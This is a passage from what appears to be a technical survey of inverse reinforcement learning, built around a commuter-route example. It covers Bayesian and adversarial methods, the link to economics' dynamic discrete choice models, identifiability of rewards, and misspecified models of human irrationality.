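A handful of trips could support many different weights, and an algorithm that returns only one set hides this. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute a probability for every reward function instead. They start with a prior, which states how plausible each reward function is before anyone looks at the demonstrations, and update it with Bayes' theorem:

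P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward).

The result is the posterior. To calculate the probability of the demonstrations, they apply the Boltzmann formula to each action separately.

Suppose we know that our driver's weight for a minute is −0.277, and think it equally likely that his weight for scenery is 1.163 or zero. We then see him take the river road once. The probability of that choice is 40% if he likes scenery and 19% if he is indifferent to it, so the probability that he likes scenery rises from 50% to 68%. After three such trips in a row, it is 90%.

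Calculating the posterior probability of every possible reward function is infeasible when there are many states. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, instead proposes random moves between neighbouring reward functions and accepts or rejects each move according to how probable the two functions are. Over time, it visits each reward function roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

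Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average reward under the posterior also minimises the expected loss over the posterior, so an agent needs only that average to choose how to act. After one trip on the river road, the driver's average weight for scenery is 0.79, or 2.8 minutes, so an agent choosing a route for him should still take the motorway.

They also prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of the Bayesian one. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a prior that expects most rewards to be close to zero. In tests on simulated agents that acted imperfectly, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's.

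Applying the Boltzmann formula to actions instead of whole paths can change the predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model of actions gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others. These percentages can change on the way back, because the routes may branch differently. Ziebart and colleagues count this as a defect, and their own model gives each route a third. But if the two overlapping routes are almost the same road, the model of actions may well predict better, because the Boltzmann formula handles duplicate options badly. The choice made little difference on the Pittsburgh taxi data, where the model of actions matched 77% of the distance.

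### The same formula in economics

Economists developed a parallel set of methods, called dynamic discrete choice, in the 1980s. Daniel McFadden had modelled single choices between options such as bus and car, and John Rust extended the approach to sequences of choices in 1987. Both used random utility models, in which each option's utility includes a random shock that the researcher cannot observe.

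The softmax, which is machine learning's name for the Boltzmann formula, follows from the distribution of the shocks. The chance that a Gumbel shock is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). If we add an independent shock to the value Q of each route, the chance that every total is below x is

exp(−e^(Q₁ − x)) × exp(−e^(Q₂ − x)) × … = exp(−e^(−x) × (e^Q₁ + e^Q₂ + …)).

Each route contributes e^Q to the sum in the brackets. The chance that a route has the highest total is its share of that sum, which is exactly the softmax.

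The match also holds for sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust show that the average shock for the action a person chooses equals the entropy of the person's policy times the scale of the shocks. Maximum causal entropy IRL adds the same amount to the reward as a bonus for unpredictability. The two fields therefore solve the same equations and, with the same features, estimate the same weights.

They can still imply different things about what is good for the driver, even though his percentages are the same in both cases. Suppose the city closes both scenic roads. If hidden shocks explain his choices, he had a good reason each time he left the motorway, and the closure leaves him worse off by the equivalent of 2.5 minutes a day. If his choices include random mistakes, the motorway was the best route every day, and the closure saves him about 0.9 minutes by preventing those mistakes.

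Economists also want to know how uncertain their estimates are, which flexible machine learning methods generally don't measure. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as a stand-in for the reward. They prove that this stand-in gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment, even though many other rewards fit the behaviour equally well. They can therefore calculate valid confidence intervals without having to identify the true reward.

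### Deep and adversarial versions

A weighted sum of features works only if someone has thought of the right ones. Neural networks can learn features from raw data, but they need a version of maximum entropy IRL that doesn't have to cover every state. Rawat and Rust describe one such version, guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016. It samples paths from a policy that is still learning, and reweights them to correct for the difference between that policy and the best one for the current reward.

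In the same year, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given action in a given state came from the demonstrator rather than the learner. The learner's policy earns more reward for actions that the discriminator rates as more likely to be the demonstrator's. If a learner takes our three routes equally often, the ideal discriminator gives 60% for the motorway, 55% for the river road and 23% for the hill road, so the learner shifts towards the motorway. When the learner's choices match the driver's, the discriminator gives 50% for every route. GAIL's useful output is therefore the policy rather than a reward, because the discriminator no longer ranks the routes.

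Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Levine published in 2018, tries to extract a reward that will work elsewhere. Its discriminator contains the expression

g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The function g is meant to capture the reward itself, while h captures how good a position is because of what it leads to. A clear bridge, for example, is a good place to be only because the office is ten minutes away. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The policy from GAIL failed completely, but a robot that learned afresh from AIRL's reward found a way to crawl.

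AIRL's guarantee holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward depends only on the state. The guarantee doesn't apply to a driver who hates turning right across traffic, because his reward depends on the action.

### When copying is enough

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and fits a rule that predicts the action from the state. It does not require an MDP or the assumption that the person is trying to maximise anything. But a small error can take the learned rule into a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make further errors. This problem is known as covariate shift. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) says that policies from IRL are often more robust because they avoid it.

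Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. It approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, while a rule that copied the demonstrator in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The setup favoured IRL because the true reward depended on 64 regions of the grid, and the algorithm was given their locations.

A reward also helps when the environment changes. If roadworks add ten minutes to the motorway, a copied policy still sends our driver along it half the time, whereas the fitted weights predict that he will take it on 6% of mornings, the river road on 75% and the hill road on 19%. Field experiments offer some evidence that such predictions can work for real people. Rawat and Rust cite two studies that fitted a model to a control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

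But errors in the weights also carry over to new settings. If both scenic roads also pass his daughter's school, the weight for scenery includes the value of dropping her off, and we will overestimate how much he values scenic roads in another town. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city traffic without separating people's preferences from the way city traffic moves. The car may drive well in the city and fail in the countryside, just as a copied policy might.

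When the environment stays the same and data are plentiful, copying behaviour can be better than inferring a reward. Copying reproduces people's habits and mistakes without needing a model of why they occur, whereas fitting a reward under the wrong behavioural model distorts them.

### The cost of solving the problem forwards

To check how well a reward explains behaviour, an algorithm must know what someone with that reward would do, so it has to solve the MDP. It then adjusts the reward and solves the MDP again. With 10,000 states, one round of policy iteration, a standard solution method, can take about a trillion (10,000³) operations. If the state has six continuous variables and we divide each into 100 steps, there are a trillion states.

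Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, find it odd that standard inverse reinforcement learning replaces the easier problem of imitation with repeated rounds of the harder problem of reinforcement learning. Their remedy is to start the learner from states that the demonstrator visited. In a maze with 20 junctions and two exits from each, only one of which is right, a learner that starts at the entrance and guesses at random has about one chance in a million of getting through on each attempt. If it can start at the last junction, learn the right turn there and then move back one junction at a time, it needs only about 40 attempts. Swamy and colleagues prove that starting from the demonstrator's states can make learning exponentially faster, and they also found large speed-ups on simulated control tasks.

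In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proposed a different shortcut, which is to estimate directly from the data how often people take each action in each state. These frequencies replace the policy that the algorithm would otherwise have to recompute for every candidate reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm does the heavy computation only once, at the start. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (2021) describes how machine learning researchers later brought this method into IRL. Economists are still improving it, and Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that makes estimation up to a thousand times faster.

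*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes ValueWalk, a successor to PolicyWalk that searches over action values instead of rewards. It can then compute rewards from values by subtraction, which avoids having to solve the MDP to compute values from rewards. For example, if an action has a value of −3 and what follows is worth −2 on average, the immediate reward must be −1.

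Other methods save time by doing less work between updates of the reward. Guided cost learning runs only a few steps of reinforcement learning before each update. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that updates a neural network reward function after every observed action instead of waiting for complete demonstrations, and reports that this method converges much faster than competing ones.

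Some recent algorithms also avoid estimating the transition probabilities by learning directly from records of what followed each action. Rawat and Rust warn that these algorithms implicitly assume people know the true probabilities, so they can still mistake a driver's false belief about traffic for a dislike of bridges.

### Inferring what is off limits

Sometimes a person avoids something because it is forbidden or impossible, and a rule describes this better than a large negative reward. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer such rules together with people's preferences. Their algorithm sorts demonstrations into groups with similar preferences and fits maximum entropy weights to each group. For each state that nobody visited, it then calculates how much more probable the observed paths would be if that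 state were forbidden. If the increase is large enough, it adds the state to a list of constraints that everyone shares.

The same reasoning works for our driver. Suppose the map shows another scenic road that takes 22 minutes. His fitted weights predict that he would take it on 48% of trips, so if he hasn't taken it once in a hundred mornings, it is probably closed to him. An hour-long road with no scenery would attract fewer than one trip in 100,000, so we can't tell from its absence in his records whether it is closed to him.

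Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with 20 simulated trips, half by an agent that liked grass and half by one that liked rocks. It correctly marked the water, which neither agent could enter, as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither agent had visited. With so few trips, the algorithm could not distinguish a forbidden square from one that was merely out of the way. Even with many more, it could not determine whether a road our driver never takes is closed or unknown to him.

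## Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward

Watching someone for longer settles some questions about what they want, but even a perfect record of their behaviour fits many reward functions. This is true even when we know exactly how the person's wants lead to actions, and far more reward functions fit when we have to infer that link as well.

### Moving reward around

Suppose the woman who likes pastries has two ways to reach her office. She can turn right at the end of her street and drive straight there, or turn left to a café and drive on afterwards. Her discount factor is 0.9 for each stage of the trip. Either column of rewards in this table explains what she does:

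| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right, straight to the office | 2 | 2 |
| Turn left, to the café | 0 | 9 |
| Drive on from the café to the office | 3 | −7 |

The café route returns 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 with the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × (−7) = 2.7 with the shaped reward. Both rewards make the café route better than turning right by the same margin, so they predict the same behaviour. But under the original reward the woman enjoys driving with a pastry in her hand, while under the shaped reward she loves going to the café and hates leaving it.

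Potential shaping turns the original reward into the shaped one. We choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here the café has a potential of 10 and every other place has 0, so going to the café gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 and leaving it loses 10. Over a trip through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions come to

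[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The driver can't choose where she starts, so the return of every policy changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Boltzmann rationality also predicts the same behaviour, because the values of all the actions available in a state fall by the same Φ(s), so the differences between those values don't change.

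Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, and that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do so. They were looking for safe ways to give a learning machine extra hints. If we reward a robot for each step towards a goal but don't penalise it for stepping away, it may collect more reward by going back and forth than by arriving. Potential shaping prevents this by taking back the added reward when the robot steps away. Because this shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, anyone trying to infer a reward from behaviour cannot detect it.

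### How much one record leaves open

The feasible set contains every reward function that fits a person's policy under a given behavioural model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this set exactly for maximum causal entropy, the model in which a person gets a bonus for unpredictability. We can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

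r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state),

where λ is the weight of the bonus, equivalent to 1/β. The behaviour fixes the first term and tells us nothing about v.

Counting gives the same answer. In a town with 100 junctions and three possible turns at each, the reward function has 300 numbers. The policy gives us only 200 independent numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction must add up to 1. That leaves 100 numbers free, one for each junction.

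A person who always acts optimally reveals even less. If the driver turns left every morning, we learn only that the café route is at least as good as the direct one. If she turns left 67% of the time, and we know that β = 1, we also learn that the café route's reward is higher by 0.7, because the rate of her apparent lapses depends on how strongly she prefers the café.

Any reward in Cao and colleagues' feasible set will do for predicting or advising her in the same circumstances, since they all rank her policies in the same order. The choice between them matters when something changes. Suppose the café closes and turning left now leads straight to the office. With the original reward, turning left is worth 0 and turning right is worth 2, so she turns left on 12% of mornings. With the shaped reward, turning left is worth 9 because the bonus of 9 no longer comes with a penalty for leaving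 the café, so she turns left on more than 99%. If we knew she got the bonus for arriving at the café, we could remove it, but her earlier trips don't show whether she valued arriving there or turning left.

The two rewards also lead to different choices when patience changes. With a discount factor of 0.5, the café route has a value of 1.5 under the original reward and 5.5 under the shaped one, so it remains the better choice only under the shaped reward.

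### Learning from several environments

The same differences can help us narrow the feasible set. Let L, R and D be the rewards for turning left, turning right and driving on from the café. The driver's choices while the café is open imply that L + 0.9D − R = 0.7. If she turns left on 12% of mornings after it closes, we also know that L − R = −2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives D = 3, which rules out the shaped reward. We still don't know L and R separately, but raising both by the same amount would not change her choices, because she always makes exactly one of the two turns.

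Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for processes that never end. If we know a person's policies under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, we can determine the reward up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check whether two environments differ enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Suppose two people share a reward but live in towns with different traffic, and each town has 100 junctions with three possible turns at each. Each person's behaviour leaves one unknown value per junction, which makes 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues' formula must give the same reward for both people for every turn at every junction, which provides 300 equations. We can determine the reward up to a constant exactly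 when 199 of those equations are independent. In practice, researchers have to estimate the traffic from data, and even a small error can make dependent equations look independent, so Rolland and colleagues also provide a condition for estimated traffic.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers the case where the researcher chooses the environments. If the researcher can impose any transition probabilities, recovering as much of the reward as is theoretically possible takes only a small number of experiments, which grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem. Researchers cannot change a real person's environment so freely, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen changes could reveal more about the person's reward than years of ordinary observation.

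Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many people we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment that contains a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, including what people do. A driver may hate rain, but it rains as often whichever way she turns, so none of her choices reveals how much she hates it. Her dislike matters if a city planner is deciding whether to put a roof over her street.

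These methods also assume that the reward stays the same while the environment changes. But two drivers in different towns may want different things, and one driver may want different things after she moves. If we drop this assumption, each environment adds a new reward to infer and the extra equations no longer help. Rolland and colleagues have the more modest goal of finding conditions under which data from two environments are enough to predict the best behaviour in a third, even though those data do not determine the reward.

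### Wants and competence

So far, we have assumed that we know how the driver turns her wants into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when we don't. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes, but we see only the resulting policy.

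Suppose the driver takes the bridge every morning, which is usually the quickest route. She may want short trips and plan well. Or she may want long trips and plan so badly that she always chooses the worst route for that goal. Or she may want nothing at all, and have a planner that takes the bridge whatever her reward is. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and so does any other reward function if we pair it with a planner that always takes the bridge regardless.

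Observing her in other towns would not distinguish between these explanations, because a planner that minimises −R behaves exactly like one that maximises R on every road network. This makes the problem more serious than potential shaping, which new environments can expose.

Mindermann and Armstrong use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how far a machine that tries to help a person could fall short of the best plan. Suppose that, under some reward function, the best plan scores 10 and the worst scores 0. A plan that scores 6 falls 4 short of the best. Under the negative of that function, the best score is 0 and the same plan scores −6, so it falls 6 short. The two shortfalls add up to 10 for any plan, so one of them must be at least 5. Both functions fit the person's behaviour, so whatever the machine does, it could fall short by at least half the difference between the best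 and worst scores.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Mindermann and Armstrong show that we cannot identify a person's reward by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists routinely do, if we measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which counts the explanation with the shortest program as the simplest. This method therefore does not let us reject the explanation that the woman wants long trips and always fails to get them, even though it looks contrived.

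A program that contains the driver's true reward and planner can generate her policy by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But we can turn that shortest program into a complete explanation by adding a few words, such as "the reward is always zero, and the planner outputs this policy". This empty explanation is therefore about as short as any explanation can be. We can also explain the same policy with the negative of the true reward by adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, so we can hardly use simplicity to tell a person's reward from its negative.

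The argument depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the argument to languages that can express operations such as "take the negative" briefly, as every ordinary language can.

They also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the empty one, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are, and the behaviour doesn't contain this information. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which answers to the Allais problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

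We cannot use the length of the shortest program for a person's behaviour to decide which part of it to label as the reward. The program would probably work much as the person does, with something inside it that represents wants, but we could still call the whole program a planner and set the reward to zero.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that we need normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We cannot get these assumptions from observation, which they compare to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Boltzmann rationality already includes the assumption that β is positive. For a single choice, a negative β with the sign of every value flipped would give the same probabilities.

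### How people read one another

People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. If you see a man run for a bus and miss it, you assume he wanted to catch it. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and reply that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The important question is whether people also have evidence that the theorem leaves out.

What people say about their wants is also behaviour, so a complete record of their behaviour already includes it. A man who runs for a bus can tell us that he wanted to catch it, but if he plans badly enough to run for buses he wants to miss, he could also say the opposite of what he means. We can use his words as evidence only if we assume that people usually say what they want. We need to make this assumption only once to use everything anyone has ever said about their wants, but it is only roughly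 true. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the order of the survey questions changes.

The theorem applies when we see only a person's behaviour, so knowledge of how the mind works would be additional evidence. If we could look inside the driver's brain, we might find that it compares the two routes before she chooses, or that it repeats yesterday's turn without comparing anything. Such findings could rule out the explanation that she wants nothing. But somebody would still have to decide whether the comparison reflects what she wants or an urge she would be better off without.

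We could also try to infer people's planners by assuming that human minds make good use of limited time and memory, as resource rationality proposes. Mindermann and Armstrong think this could in theory tell us a great deal, but they object that it is extremely difficult in practice and that it wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

People also start with assumptions about one another that come from having similar minds. When you see a stranger burn her hand, you assume she feels what you would feel. You know about your own pain from feeling it as well as from your behaviour, so you start with an example that a machine observing only behaviour doesn't have. You still have to assume that the stranger is like you, though biology gives you good reason to.

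We still need assumptions, although these replies show that they may be few and widely shared. Hardly anyone would design a machine that assumes people want the opposite of what they pursue. Cases are harder when people don't share the assumptions needed to settle them. For example, the driver's morning pastry could be something she wants or a lapse. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and her friends may disagree about which is right.

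### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Even if we accept some assumptions and choose a behavioural model, it will not be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. So we need to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

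Simulations suggest that an algorithm can infer the wrong reward if it uses the wrong model of an agent's irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, compared algorithms that were given the agent's type of irrationality with algorithms that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward far more than the type of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it does not look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is nearly as large as the distant one, or larger.

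Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors each behavioural model can tolerate. If we assume that people act optimally, any departure from that assumption can make the inferred reward wrong. If we instead assume Boltzmann rationality, the inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. This condition is plausible for many everyday choices, but people did not meet it in the learning experiment where they preferred a symbol worth 7.5 cents to one worth 25 cents.

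A machine may also need to compare policies that are not optimal, for example when the best one is unavailable. It can rank them all correctly only if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational and the machine models the person that way. The model can have the wrong β, because that only rescales the reward.

These results require the inferred reward to give exactly the right optimal policies or ranking of policies, so they don't distinguish a small error from a severe one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. The paper then proves three discouraging theorems.

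One theorem concerns small errors in the policy, which could come from a flawed model or too little data. If the policy may be even slightly wrong, no behavioural model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1. For example, the driver might take the bridge on 50.1% of mornings if she very slightly prefers it, and on 49.9% if she very slightly prefers the ring road. Her behaviour is almost the same in both cases, although her preferences are opposite. A driver who is almost indifferent loses very little if we send her the wrong way, and the distance is large only because it measures her loss as a share of the most she could have lost.

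A small error in the assumed discount factor can also make the inferred reward misleading. Suppose the driver always turns left to the café, and we assume a discount factor of 0.9. Her behaviour then fits a reward of −900 for turning left and 1,003 for driving on from the café, because −900 + 0.9 × 1,003 = 2.7. But if her discount factor is really 0.89, the café route is worth about −7.3 under this reward, and the better choice would be to turn right. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions make a difference, even the smallest error in the discount factor means we cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. Their result holds for all the standard behavioural models.

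The remaining theorem gives the same result for transition probabilities. Suppose we believe the bridge is clear on 75% of mornings. We then can't distinguish a driver who gets −1 for setting out across it, whatever the traffic, from one who gets +99 if it is clear and −301 if it is jammed, since 0.75 × 99 − 0.25 × 301 = −1. If the bridge is really clear on only 70% of mornings, the second driver's average is −21.

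Both examples rely on enormous rewards that almost cancel out. An algorithm that favoured small or simple rewards would not choose these, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these problems. For example, if only one kind of event carries reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But a restriction only helps if the true reward satisfies it too. Their theorems establish what can't be guaranteed without such restrictions, but not how large the error will usually be.

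### Impatience

People often seem to discount the future hyperbolically, which makes it harder to say what behaviour their reward implies. Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16 and enjoying the benefits has 30. If a reward t steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

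The person's next action depends on how well they understand themselves. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. With a constant discount factor, all three would behave the same way.

Skalse and Abate prove that we may be unable to tell what a more patient version of the person would do, even if we know which type they are, know their exact discount function and have unlimited data. In the café example, a hyperbolic driver with the original reward values the café route at 3/2 = 1.5, so she prefers turning right, which is worth 2. A reward of 5 for turning left and −7 for driving on gives the café route the same value, 5 − 7/2 = 1.5, and so predicts the same behaviour. But with a constant discount factor of 0.9, the route is worth 2.7 under the original reward and −1.3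 under the alternative, so a patient driver would visit the café only under the original reward.

The theorem applies to nearly every environment in which each episode ends after a limited number of steps, unless the person's discount over the first step equals the constant factor we want to use. This matters because people who regret their impatience may want help acting as their patient selves would. But the theorem covers behaviour in only one environment, so observing the driver after the café closes could still help us choose between the two rewards.

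### More hopeful results

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion than Skalse and Abate, although they begin with a theorem as negative as any of theirs. They show that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they can construct for any set of demonstrations a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model only at the precise actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a dataset so closely.

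Their main theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the probability of each action depends on the reward in a well-behaved way, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed policies,

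where c measures how sharply the data favour one reward over others. The divergence is an average over the situations the person actually meets, so a model that is wrong only about rare situations does little harm. If we halve the divergence, we halve the largest error that the theorem allows.

This bound can be loose. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence when the only mistake is in the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is about 7.3. A model could reach that figure by giving each of the person's actual choices a probability of about 1 in 1,400. A limit that allows such a bad model guarantees little about accuracy, although typical errors may be far smaller.

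Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby place worth 1 or risk a longer trip to a goal whose value the algorithm had to infer. As the researchers made the person more short-sighted, or more overconfident about controlling their own movements, the error in the inferred value grew gradually.

They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and tried to infer the pad's position from how ten people flew. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, then gradually moved the assumed behavioural model from nearly perfect play towards this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model did.

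Skalse and Abate criticise this work for assuming that exactly one reward fits the data best, which sets aside the problem of feasible sets. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure errors by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, even though functions with very different numbers can rank all policies in the same order and functions with very similar numbers can rank them in opposite orders. Their third criticism is that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits, give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could get a very bad reward without knowing it.

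The disagreement is largely about how flexible the reward function should be. Skalse and Abate let every transition have its own reward, so large rewards can cancel out. In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm inferred a single number whose meaning was already specified. Their results are good evidence that a better behavioural model helps when we know what a person cares about and only need to find out how much, or where. They aren't evidence about cases where the person also cares about something the researchers left out. If a Lunar Lander player had come down early to save fuel, the algorithm would have inferred that the pad was closer than it was.

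## Inferring what people want when they make mistakes

A more accurate behavioural model gave a more accurate reward for the Lunar Lander players, so researchers have tried to build people's mistakes into the model. Boltzmann rationality, the usual model in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as they become more costly. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same costly mistake every day, and an algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that they want to smoke. A richer algorithm looks for the combination of wants, beliefs and biases that best explains what the person did:

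P(reward, beliefs, biases | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, beliefs, biases) × P(reward, beliefs, biases).

The last term is the prior, and it includes the assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong showed we can't avoid.

### The doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, imagine a woman walking to lunch in a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She ignores the nearer branch, walks most of the way to the café and then goes into the other branch, which is on her route. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch. A model with only random errors has to treat part of her walk as a mistake, but a model that includes hyperbolic discounting can explain the whole walk as her giving in to temptation.

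Suppose she divides the value of a meal by one plus the number of minutes until she eats it, and a doughnut is worth 10. The nearer branch is three minutes away and the café is seven. The second branch, which she passes on the way, is three minutes from the café. If a meal at the café is worth C, she sets out for it only if C/8 is more than 10/4, so C must be above 20. At the door of the second branch she can have a doughnut immediately, and she gives in only if C/4 is less than 10, so C must be below 40. Although she ate a doughnut, we can infer from her walk that the café meal is worth two to four times as much to her.

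A woman who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid it. If that route takes nine minutes, she chooses it when C is between 25 and 40. She goes straight to the nearer branch when C is below 25, and can trust herself to walk past the doughnuts when it is above 40.

False beliefs complicate this inference. The longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed that day. If the woman didn't know it was closed, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the café, in which case her detour isn't evidence of how she feels about doughnuts. Evans and colleagues therefore calculate a probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness that their model allows.

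In the most striking example, someone eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes the long route to the café on the other. The model, which accounts for temptation, gives a 0.59 probability that this person prefers the café. If temptation is left out of the model, it infers that the person prefers doughnuts and attributes the café trip to noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them, close to an even split, thought the walker preferred the café. The walker is fictional and has no true preference to check against, so the result shows only that the algorithm's inferences somewhat resemble people's.

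### When a mistake reveals more than a good decision

Mistakes can even make a reward easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulations to show how much harm the wrong behavioural model can do, but they also compared optimal agents with biased ones whose bias the algorithm knew. They created each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. For example, they made agents too optimistic by altering the transition probabilities, and short-sighted by cutting off later rewards.

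In one simulation, a driver wants to merge between two cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead always merges, however much she cares about speed. One who plans only three steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed, but tries to overtake by leaving the road if she cares a lot. The algorithm used the driver's behaviour to estimate the probability of each of four possible rewards. It typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, which is no better than guessing, when the driver planned seven steps ahead, and about 50% when she planned three.

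The same happened in small, randomly generated environments. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested could reveal more about what someone wants than optimal behaviour could, if the bias had the right strength and the algorithm saw enough actions. Random errors were among the seven, because how often someone errs depends on how much they prefer the better option.

The algorithm has to know the bias to benefit from it. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality and the agent had some other bias, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. But Chan and colleagues accept that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model of the bias. Each of their agents also had only one bias, whereas a real person has many at once.

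### Limited attention

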